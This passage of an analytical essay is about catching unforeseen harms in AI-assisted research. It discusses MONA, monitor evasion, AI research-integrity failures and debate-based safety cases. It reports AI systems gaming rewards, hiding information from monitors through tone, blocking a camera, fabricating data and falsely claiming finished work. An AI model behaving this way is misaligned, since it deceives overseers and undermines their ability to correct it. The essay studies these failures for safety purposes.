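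A human specialist may add more to a panel than another model would. By Kohli's formula, a tenth model with the usual correlation would raise the panel of nine from 2.18 independent judges to 2.21, while a person whose errors were uncorrelated with the models' would raise it to 2.62. The specialist can add this much only by writing down hazards before reading the designer's file or asking an AI system for ideas. If all nine members of the refrigerant panel start from the same assistant's list, they may miss the hazards it omits.

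### Structured reviews in engineering

Engineers have developed reviews that make people look beyond the first hazards they think of. In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, a team goes through a plant's design part by part and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature or pressure. "More pressure" in a pipe might lead the team to ask what happens if a valve sticks. The guide words make it harder to skip part of the design, but the team still has to recognise the consequences. A team in 1930 could have applied "reverse" and "more" to every pipe in a refrigerator and recorded each leak as a danger of fire or poisoning, without considering what the gas would do in the stratosphere.

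In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. This lets people voice doubts about a plan that their colleagues support. The scientific evidence usually cited for the method is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. More reasons may include more good ones, but the experiment did not show what share of the real causes people would find.

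Researchers also can't tell from the number of hazards in a HAZOP or premortem report how many the team missed. To find out, they need either a design whose faults they already know, as in the NASA documents, or a long record of later accidents.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the argument separately and noted their concerns, then met to suggest ways the model could do harm.

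DeepMind had argued that an AI system would need the stealth of a highly skilled person to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops less skilled people from doing so. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over 460 million dollars. Ordinary controls failed in both cases, even though nobody was hiding anything. The reviewers concluded that an AI system with similar access could cause severe harm just by being unreliable. They could not tell whether DeepMind meant its argument to cover such mistakes.

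The reviewers looked for flaws in the argument and found some, but nobody knows how many it contained, and therefore what share they found. Their separate notes could still be used to estimate the total by capture-recapture. Six reviewers are enough to meet the minimum that Briand and colleagues recommend.

Such an estimate would still leave out any hazard that none of the six reviewers could have thought of, because it would appear on no list and so affect neither the overlap between lists nor the number of hazards that only one reviewer found. Two careful teams in 1930 could have agreed almost completely about the dangers of CFCs, and the formula would have suggested that they had missed almost nothing. The refrigerant panel can therefore treat a high estimate as a reason to send the file back, but a low one doesn't show that the list is complete. The possibility of an inconceivable hazard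 belongs in the risk that remains if the argument is flawed, and the panel can't estimate that risk from the reviewers' lists.

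## Supervising how AI systems do research

Besides estimating how many hazards are missing, the refrigerant panel can examine how the AI system did its research, since people may be able to judge a method even when they cannot judge its result. The panel can ask which experiments the system chose, what it discarded and how it dealt with surprising results. If the panel is involved early enough, it can also influence what developers reward while the system learns.

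### Rewarding steps in mathematics and in research

Researchers first rewarded individual steps to give AI models more detailed feedback. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues tried this on mathematical word problems in 2022, and Hunter Lightman and colleagues extended the work in 2023. Grading only the final answer doesn't show which of twenty lines was wrong, and it gives full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. Some later methods score a step automatically by how often it leads to a correct final answer. Using final answers to judge steps carries little risk in mathematics, because a step is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion.

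In 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought gave a separate safety reason for supervising how AI systems work. They argued that a system trained on measured results learns to make the measurements look good. On this view, developers should not reward an AI system for effects its overseer did not understand, even if those effects look beneficial, so the overseer has to judge a step before seeing where it leads. Automatic scores based on results would defeat the purpose, and Farquhar and colleagues rule them out in MONA, their method for training AI systems on an overseer's foresight.

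### How MONA works

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through a plan that needs at least two steps and that its developers would reject if they understood it. Suppose the refrigerant's designer proposes a set of safety tests and earns a reward when its molecule passes them. It could propose valid but easy tests, then design a molecule that passes. An overseer who looks at either step alone might see nothing wrong.

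In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Let *sᵢ* be the situation at step *i*, *aᵢ* the action and *r* the reward. Training favours the action with the highest value of

*r*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + E[Σ *γ*ʲ⁻ⁱ *r*(*sⱼ*, *aⱼ*)]

where the sum covers every later step *j*, E stands for the expected value, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. Because of this sum, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the earlier decision to propose easy ones, whether or not anyone noticed it. MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's judgement, so that training favours the action with the highest value of

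*rᴵ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + *rᴬ*(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

Here *rᴵ* is the immediate reward for the step, and *rᴬ* is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve a step that prepares for later ones.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule the system has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a step sound more useful than it is. In the refrigerant project, before anyone ran a test, a toxicologist could score it by how much it would reveal about the molecule. Easy tests would score badly, and the designer would gain nothing when the molecule later passed them.

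### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same feedback for both methods. In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the thorough tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

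In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70 percent of the time, while nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with doubt. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model did about as well as it could without nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

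In one of the loan experiments, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. Some of the concealment therefore seems to have come from the model's existing tendency not to mention nationality, rather than from pressure to avoid the monitor.

The last task was a simple game in which a program pushed blocks into a hole. It earned 1 point for each block and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a block falling in. In a hypothetical example, the intended solution takes five moves and scores 0.95, while blocking the camera and then pushing in both blocks takes fifteen moves and scores 1.85. Programs trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA program did not. Random errors in the overseer's approval made good behaviour less consistent.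 Even with large errors, there was a setting between MONA and ordinary training that solved the task without cheating.

These demonstrations were small. The researchers knew the trick in advance, and both language tasks had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct in simpler ways.

The choice of approval signal also matters. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how well that decision scored. The trick returned because summaries could sway the copy through their tone. Expert advice can have a similar effect. If an overseer asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do, traders may notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score, and the overseer will then unknowingly reward the trick. The refrigerant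 panel should therefore ask its advisers whether an experiment would expose harm, not whether it would help the refrigerant win approval.

### A sensible step with an effect nobody predicted

MONA may prevent some harms that nobody foresees. Suppose developers train a system by having it design thousands of molecules and rewarding it whenever one passes laboratory tests. If the tests detect most poisons but miss a certain kind, molecules that produce that kind will pass more often than other harmful ones. Training could then steer the system towards them, even though neither the system nor its developers know the poison exists. Under MONA, passing the tests would not add to the reward for earlier design decisions, so the gap in the tests would not influence training in this way.

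But if the overseer cannot foresee an effect, the approval score cannot reflect it. Suppose the designer proposes replacing one atom in the molecule to make the fluid less flammable. The chemist agrees that this should work, and it does. Years later, a soil microbe turns one of the new breakdown products into a compound that stunts crops. The designer did not hide this effect to win approval, and the chemist judged reasonably from the available evidence.

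The size of each step also matters, because MONA cannot remove a trick that fits within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps no larger than an overseer can accurately evaluate. "Search four million molecules and recommend one" is far too large a step for the panel to judge. If the panel divides it into a thousand small decisions, the chemist can understand each one, but several of them together could still cause harm.

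### How honest research can lead to a wrong assessment

AI systems may do much of the research that people rely on to decide whether something is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider this possibility for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In the plan they examine, AI agents and people study the next, more capable AI system and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goals. They argue that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

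Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in artificial tests. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to real use. Bowkis and colleagues class this among tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence. The paper does not discuss chemicals, but the refrigerant panel has to make a similar judgement when it uses a ninety-day rat study to predict the effects of forty years of leaks.

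People make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors of AI researchers could be harder to find:

- Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers overlook.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not expect. An agent might, for example, give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is taking part in a test.
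- Agents with the same training and data tend to make the same mistakes, as studies of AI models' errors on exam questions and other tasks have also found.
- AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and connections between studies become harder to trace.
- Some arguments may depend on concepts that people cannot follow.

These are mostly predictions, but Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that current models already produce misleading work. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. They add that many present errors are fairly easy to catch. Their point about approval also applies to MONA, which rewards steps that look good to an overseer. A research system trained with MONA would have less reason to set up tricks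 across several steps, but within each step it could still make the mistakes that its overseers tend to miss.

An assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the refrigerant harms crops, and each of ten studies would miss the harm half the time. All ten find nothing. If their errors are independent, the chance of harm falls to

(0.2 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.8)

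or about 1 in 4,100. But if all ten rely on the same model of soil, so that they all detect the harm or all miss it, they are worth only one study. The chance of harm is then (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8), or 1 in 9. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such connections can be hard to find, since several studies may depend on each other as a group even when no two of them seem related. The panel could ask an AI system to select a few key studies, which would be easier to combine, but it would then have to trust the system's selection.

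For these reasons, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight are enough. Debate and amplification split a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those still require difficult judgements, such as how well the results of a rat study apply to people. Splitting helps only if the smaller judgements are easier than the original. Most protocols also rely on a simple rule for combining the answers, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator can express these connections in its probabilities, but it still has to learn them, and the panel may have no reliable record to teach it from.

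### Faults in AI-run research

Several studies have looked for faults in research by AI systems. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them. They invented a task so that neither program could have seen it before. They found no sign that either program used the final test data for training. But both programs sometimes replaced the supplied data with a small sample or made-up data, and some of their papers did not mention this.

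Both programs also chose which experiment to report partly by its final test results. This defeats the purpose of a final test, because an experiment chosen for its good score may just have been lucky. Luo and colleagues gave each program five experiments, ranked by their results during development, then rearranged the test scores so that the lowest-ranked experiment had the best score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49 percent of the time, but never with the original scores. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent. An AI system designing refrigerants could likewise run several toxicity analyses and report the one that showed the least harm, without intending to deceive.

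Such faults are hard to find in a finished report. When an AI reviewer saw only the papers, it classified projects as faulty or sound with 51 percent accuracy, about the same as chance. Its accuracy rose to 74 percent when it also saw the code and the records of the work, though it still wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. The refrigerant panel should therefore ask for the working records along with the file, and have someone check the reviewer's warnings.

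More recent systems have similar problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, most of them at American national laboratories, for unpublished follow-up projects to 15 of their papers. Nine AI agents each attempted every project, with no time limit and up to five chances to resume unfinished work. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, although the agents had received them in advance. An integrity check found faults in 114 papers. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. A paper could have more than one of these faults.

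The check was strict, because one violation was enough to fail a paper, and a mismatch may result from carelessness. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers and was also the best-performing agent, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, so the comparison between agents may be biased in its favour. Still, 128 of the 135 papers came without adequate files or records, such as plans dated before the experiments, which an overseer would need to tell whether an agent had changed its aims after seeing the results.

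Lee and colleagues read the working records for 64 of the papers to see how the agents went wrong. In 58 cases the agent had accepted weak checks of its own work, and in 21 it had reduced the task without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned runs out of its schedule, then used that schedule to check whether it had finished. The check showed that all 41 runs were complete. The refrigerant's designer could make the same mistake by listing hazards and then confirming that it had examined everything on the list.

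Older models often failed to use evidence they had collected themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields, such as identifying unknown substances in a solution. In a sample of the reasoning records, the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the records, including its own, but its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a smaller sample. Changing the software that organised the model's work made little difference to its success, which suggests that developers cannot correct careless reasoning just by building a better procedure around the model.

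Newer models may be better at weighing evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that modern reasoning models can calculate exactly how evidence should change a set of probabilities, and remain consistent over more than ten pieces of data. This does not show that they will do the calculation in the middle of a long project.

A model's existing beliefs about a subject can also override the data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers changed the evidence in ten tasks about genes so that it supported a different answer. The agents often ignored the change, but they followed the new evidence when meaningless codes replaced the gene names. AI judges with standard instructions scored an agent that followed the changed evidence above one that ignored it only about 12 percent of the time, though new instructions reversed this preference. The refrigerant panel could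 have some agents analyse the toxicity data without knowing the molecule's name, in case they assume that fluids of its type are harmless. It should also let them answer that the data are insufficient. In the gene study, this option made some agents less likely to give the expected answer after the researchers removed the evidence, without reducing their accuracy when the data were complete.

### Whether anyone understands the research

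People can spot a fault in AI-run research only if they understand what the system did. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test this understanding with *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible for it at short notice, in an oral examination of perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

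At least one person must be able to explain each important part, including the design, the main choices in the code and the reasons for changes along the way. They must also show that they have considered the results properly. The auditors do not ask for explanations that nobody in the field could give, such as why a model behaves as it does. They grade what people understood when they accepted the work, not what they have learned since. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the staff can show they understand it.

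Auditors would not have to examine all the work. If staff fail to understand a fraction *f* of it, *n* random audits have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one failure. If that fraction is a quarter, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding one. If it is one-twentieth, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. A similar fall would occur if reviewers wrote the same number of comments as before on nearly three times as much code. The figures therefore suggest that reviewers'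 attention is spread more thinly, but they do not measure how much anyone understands, and practices inside the leading companies may differ.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit. If it works, it will show whether the staff know enough to notice a harm that could be worked out from existing knowledge, though they may still overlook it. It would not reveal a harm that could not be worked out that way. For example, the engineers who adopted CFCs around 1930 could probably have explained their choice well enough to pass.

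### A procedure for the refrigerant project

If the panel can set rules before the refrigerant research begins, it could require the designer and its human staff to search for hazards early, record their predictions, keep negative results, list untested assumptions and decide in advance when to stop. Nobody has tested this combination, but several of the rules address faults that researchers have found in AI systems.

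The search for hazards should begin before anyone knows which molecules cool best, because once the designer has a favourite, everyone has a reason to explain problems away. Separate teams could ask where each type of molecule would go after a leak and what it would come into contact with there. This mainly reduces derivable ignorance, because it gives someone time and a reason to put known facts together. It can also bring out facts that the system has already learned but nobody has asked about.

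Before each experiment, the designer should write down the result it expects and how far off the result would have to be for it to doubt its theory. Suppose it predicts that 2 percent of the leaked fluid will turn into an acid, within a range of 1 to 3 percent, and the experiment gives 6 percent. The team must then explain the difference before going on. The written prediction prevents the designer from deciding afterwards that 6 percent was to be expected. Comparing predictions with new observations can reduce underivable ignorance, because a surprising result may be the first sign of a process nobody knew about, but it can't help with effects that nobody measures.

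The team should keep every result, including failed experiments and the reasons for discarding molecules. This makes the system less likely to withhold evidence of harm, and makes it easier to find evidence that the system had but nobody asked for. Suppose the refrigerant does damage crops, and each trial has a 60 percent chance of showing this. If the designer may run three trials and report only one, there is a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) that it will have a reassuring trial to report. If it must report all three, there is a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.4³) that the panel will see at least one sign of damage. A record of studies that found no harm also lets the panel judge whether a single alarming result could be due to chance.

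A list of untested assumptions would contain entries such as "soil microbes do not change the acid", each with a note of what could happen if it is false. A reader might know of a study that contradicts an entry, which would expose a derivable harm. If nobody knows whether the entry is true, the panel can order an experiment and perhaps discover something that was previously underivable. The list should also show which studies depend on each assumption, so that the panel could see when ten reassuring studies all rely on the same soil model and avoid counting them as independent evidence. The list will still omit assumptions that nobody realises they are making.

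Finally, the panel should fix the number of trials and the rule for ending the search for hazards. The search might last at least six weeks and continue until two weeks pass without a credible new hazard. Fixing both prevents the designer from stopping as soon as the results look good and so withholding what further trials might show. It also protects the time people need to find derivable harms. It doesn't help people find underivable harms, because a search for further arguments can stop turning up new hazards while an important fact remains unobserved.

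Someone else should also check that the designer has followed these rules. An independent reviewer could keep the dated plans, compare the finished work with them and question staff about a random sample. The team also needs to be able to change a plan when it learns something, as long as it records the change and the reason. The rules will slow the project down, and a designer could satisfy some of them with predictions too vague to be proved wrong. The panel should reject such predictions before the experiments begin.

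### Careful methods and late discoveries

Careful researchers have often failed to foresee harm, and these rules might not have helped them much. A team in 1930 could have listed the assumption that CFCs have no effect after they escape into the air, but it would have lacked the knowledge and instruments to test that assumption. A good record might even have done some harm by making CFCs look safer than anyone had reason to believe.

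A sound method can shorten the time it takes to discover a harm. If the CFC team had recorded its assumption about escaped gas, later chemists would have had a specific claim to check when better instruments arrived. Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper is a partial example. It warned of a gap in knowledge about chlorine reactions on particles, and those reactions later turned out to explain the ozone loss over Antarctica. But researchers did not report that loss until eleven years after the warning, so writing down an assumption achieves little unless someone has a duty to test it.

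People can also search good records again when they learn what to look for, as Anthropic did with its security tests, but this can't undo harm that has already happened.

Earlier discovery can prevent a great deal of damage. If annual sales of the refrigerant start from nothing and grow by the same amount each year, the total sold rises with the square of time. Finding the harm after twenty years instead of forty would therefore cut the total by three-quarters. The benefit would be smaller if the damage became irreversible early. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about AI, where releasing a dangerous system could be catastrophic before anyone can correct the assessment.

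It is still an open question whether the rules speed up discovery, but researchers could study it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal for AI companies to record how long serious defects go unnoticed. Chemical companies could record the same for hazards, then compare projects with dated predictions and lists of assumptions to projects without them. They would need to allow for how closely people watched each product after release. People can use records from the research stage to decide what to watch for, but they still need physical trials and observations to find out whether it is happening.

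## Learning from trials and staged release

A harm that nobody can work out from existing facts has to be discovered by observation. The refrigerant panel could order laboratory tests, then allow a limited release and watch what happens before permitting more. For harms that an AI system causes unknowingly, Google DeepMind's safety strategy defers to methods like these.

### Four remedies for mistakes

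Shah and colleagues argue that standard safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI. They admit that this is partly because they count harm as severe only if it significantly damages humanity. They add that defences strong enough to stop an attacker should also stop an accident, and conclude that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment.

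They recommend four remedies. Developers can make AI systems more capable, because mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. They can keep AI systems out of decisions with extreme stakes, such as whether to use nuclear weapons. They can add a *shield*, a system that checks each action before it takes effect. An AI system that controlled data-centre cooling had a shield to keep it within safe operating limits. Developers can also release a system in stages, starting where little can go wrong and fixing faults along the way, as companies do with self-driving cars.

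The first three remedies depend on what people or AI systems already know. A more capable system could derive more consequences, but it could not infer the behaviour of a soil microbe that nobody has observed. People can keep AI away from extreme stakes only if they recognise them, and in 1930 a new refrigerator fluid did not look like an extreme case. A shield needs known limits to enforce, such as how hot a data centre may get, and nobody knows how much of a new acid a farm's soil can tolerate. Staged release can reveal a harm that nobody has described, if the harm appears at an early stage and someone notices it.

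Shah and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They think severe harm from a mistake is most plausible in military uses, where competition may lead people to accept the risk, and in research that produces a dangerous technology by accident. They suggest that an AI system might have developed mirror life if scientists had not already warned against it. Their general optimism therefore applies least to work like designing the refrigerant. The comparison with human mistakes is also less reassuring for new materials, since ordinary safety engineering did not prevent the damage from CFCs.

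They also warn that splitting a task into many nested parts can cause mistakes. A system working on one part may lack information about the purpose of the whole, and a system combining the answers may lack information about how the others reached them. Amplification carries this risk, so a panel that uses it to find harms could also introduce errors.

### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose a grid operator tests an AI controller 300 times and it never fails. This controller, like the refrigerant, is invented. If each trial has a chance *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The operator can ask which failure rate would make such a clean record as unlikely as 5 percent:

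(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of the left side is about −*np*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The answer is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians use the *rule of three*: if *n* trials produce no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, as long as they had more than 30 patients. If the controller completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 percent. To show with the same 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, the operator would need 3 million trials without a failure, which would take almost six years at one a minute.

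The failure rate could be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends starting from what people knew before the trials. Suppose one controller in ten has a fault that makes it fail 1 percent of the time, and the others never fail. If a controller completes 300 trials without failing, the chance that it has the fault falls from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent. This calculation requires knowing the figure of one in ten. Without such knowledge, the answer depends on the convention used to represent ignorance, and two common ones put the 95 percent limit at 1 percent and 0.64 percent.

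The rule also requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. If the operator runs all 300 trials in mild spring weather, the results reveal little about how the controller would perform in a winter storm. If the developer updates the controller, the old trials may no longer apply. The operator also has to notice every failure, which is easy when the lights go out but much harder when harm develops slowly.

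### Harms that small trials miss

The table shows how the refrigerant and the controller could each do harm that a careful trial would miss.

| Kind of harm | Refrigerant | Grid controller | Why a trial misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | The acid takes fifteen years to reach the roots of crops. | Constant small adjustments wear out transformers after ten years. | The trial ends too soon. |
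| Cumulative | Each appliance adds a harmless amount of acid to the soil. | Each software change slightly reduces the grid's spare capacity. | No single addition has a visible effect. |
| Global | The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. | A fault spreads through every connected region. | Nobody has an unaffected place for comparison, or the trial covers too small an area. |
| Triggered by scale | Two breakdown products react only at high concentrations. | Hundreds of controllers respond to the same signal at once. | The trial never reaches the level that causes the harm. |

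The results of a staged release can even improve until the stage that causes harm. Suppose a grid is short of 1,000 megawatts, and each controller responds by adding 10. One controller leaves a shortage of 990 megawatts, ten leave 900, and a hundred remove it completely. If the operator then expands to 300 controllers, they add 3,000 megawatts and create a surplus of 2,000. The earlier results gave no sign of this, but an engineer who considered the controllers acting together could have derived it.

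The length of each stage matters as much as its size. If the refrigerant's developer starts with 1,000 appliances and sells ten times as many each year, annual sales reach a billion after six years. A harm that takes eight years to appear would show up two years after that. To catch it before then, the developer would have to make each stage longer than the delay, but nobody knows how long an unknown harm takes to appear, and the ozone loss from CFCs took decades.

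Normal variation can also hide a harm. Suppose the acid reduces harvests by 1 percent, while harvests usually differ from field to field by about 10 percent. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,600 exposed fields and 1,600 unexposed ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss. Once the gas had spread around the world, they would have no unexposed fields for comparison.

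Experts on AI risk have expressed similar doubts about releasing AI models in stages. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), several said that staged release could reveal unforeseen risks and give developers time to respond. Others said that some risks appear only when a model has more users or more varied ones. One concern was that an early stage without problems could create false confidence.

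The panel can imitate some effects of scale, for instance by adding forty years' worth of the acid to a small plot in one season. This would reveal some cumulative harms early, but someone must first choose which substance to test and where. A sudden dose may also act differently from a slow one, because soil microbes have no time to adapt.

### The Iberian blackout

The blackout in continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how much ordinary testing might reveal. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel from operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Experts from two unaffected operators led the investigation. The official briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years, and the first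 caused by excessive voltage. The briefing mentions no AI controller, but one would have to deal with the same physics.

An alternating-current grid carries *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and affects the voltage. Generators can keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When a generator disconnects, it stops doing this and the voltage may rise. Other generators may then disconnect to protect their equipment, which raises the voltage further.

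At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

The investigators found several interacting causes. Many renewable generators kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional generators did not provide the required voltage control. Many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed a higher voltage than Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Operators could absorb more reactive power with shunt reactors, but they had to connect these by hand. At 12:32 they had connected about 58 percent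 of the capacity, and they had no time to connect the rest. Earlier that day they had calmed oscillations in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage.

Automatic *load shedding*, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the system, started in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The investigators recommend updating the grid's automatic defence plans to handle fast voltage changes. The shield on an AI controller would have the same weakness if engineers designed it only for emergencies they had seen before.

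Staged testing could have revealed several of the separate faults. Engineers could have tested each plant's protection settings, measured how the plant responded to a change in voltage, and timed how long staff took to connect a reactor. They could then have put the results into a simulation and looked for a chain of disconnections. The investigators say the solutions are already technically feasible, which suggests that much of the danger could have been worked out in advance. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and the investigators had detailed records from the blackout.

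A trial of one new solar plant on the real grid would probably have gone well, because the rest of the grid would have kept the voltage steady. Operators also could not safely raise the voltage across a whole country to see which plants disconnected. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid had passed its usual security calculations that morning. Those calculations check whether the grid can survive the loss of any one component, but several components disconnected within seconds.

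A good historical record would not have settled the question. Even if the grid had stayed the same, 20 years without such a blackout would rule out only rates above about 14 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. But the grid did change, so the early years are weak evidence about the risk in 2025.

### When mistakes leave time for correction

Trials are most useful when people can correct a mistake before it does much damage. In 2021 Paul Christiano called such situations *low-stakes*, meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage. A situation is not low-stakes if a single decision could cause an irreversible disaster.

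Let *L* be the most damage that one decision can do, and *k* the number of decisions an AI system makes before its developers retrain it. The stakes are low if *L* × *k* is small compared with everything that could be lost. If the training signal is also perfect, the system's total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a system that behaves as intended, grows no faster than in proportion to

*L* × *k* × √*T*

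Making a hundred times as many decisions would therefore raise the limit on the total loss only tenfold, and the limit on the average loss per decision would fall to a tenth. The system will still make mistakes, but its developers can keep correcting them.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this assumption in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In their setting, an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps twelve hours at a time and produces something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. A second copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, and needs its own safety argument.

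The safety case for the agent makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives incorrect answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

For the first claim, the developers need evidence that the agent is not avoiding good arguments during training so that the developers can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get robust evidence of this. The second claim relies on a method such as prover-estimator debate and on sufficiently reliable human judgement. For the third, the developers continue to use debates to assess every action while the agent works, and they regularly retrain it on the results. They also put the finished paper through several debates and use it only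 if it passes them all.

The low-stakes assumption supports the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being bad, and sabotage would take ten bad actions. The chance of ten or more bad actions is about one in nine million. But if one bad action is enough, the chance of sabotage is 63 percent. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a skilled saboteur could manage, which makes the argument cautious about deliberate harm. They acknowledge that the argument fails in high-stakes settings and that current techniques do not make it strong even in low-stakes ones.

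Unforeseen harm is a further difficulty because if a paper contains no false statements and the judges approve it, the debates record no error for the developers to correct. The sealed data centre also limits only what the agent can do, not what others do with its work. Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to AI research, but if it designed a refrigerant there, the stakes would rise when a company began to manufacture it.

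The table applies the assumption to several unforeseen harms.

| Unforeseen harm | Damage before correction | Low-stakes? |
|---|---|---|
| A controller cuts off one street. | A few hours without power | Yes |
| An update makes every controller in a country overshoot. | A national blackout within minutes | No, because one decision is enough |
| The refrigerant's acid builds up for twenty years before harvests fall. | Soil contamination that may last for decades | No, because the correction comes too late |
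| A mirror bacterium spreads in the wild. | Possibly permanent, because the bacterium reproduces | No, because one release may be enough |
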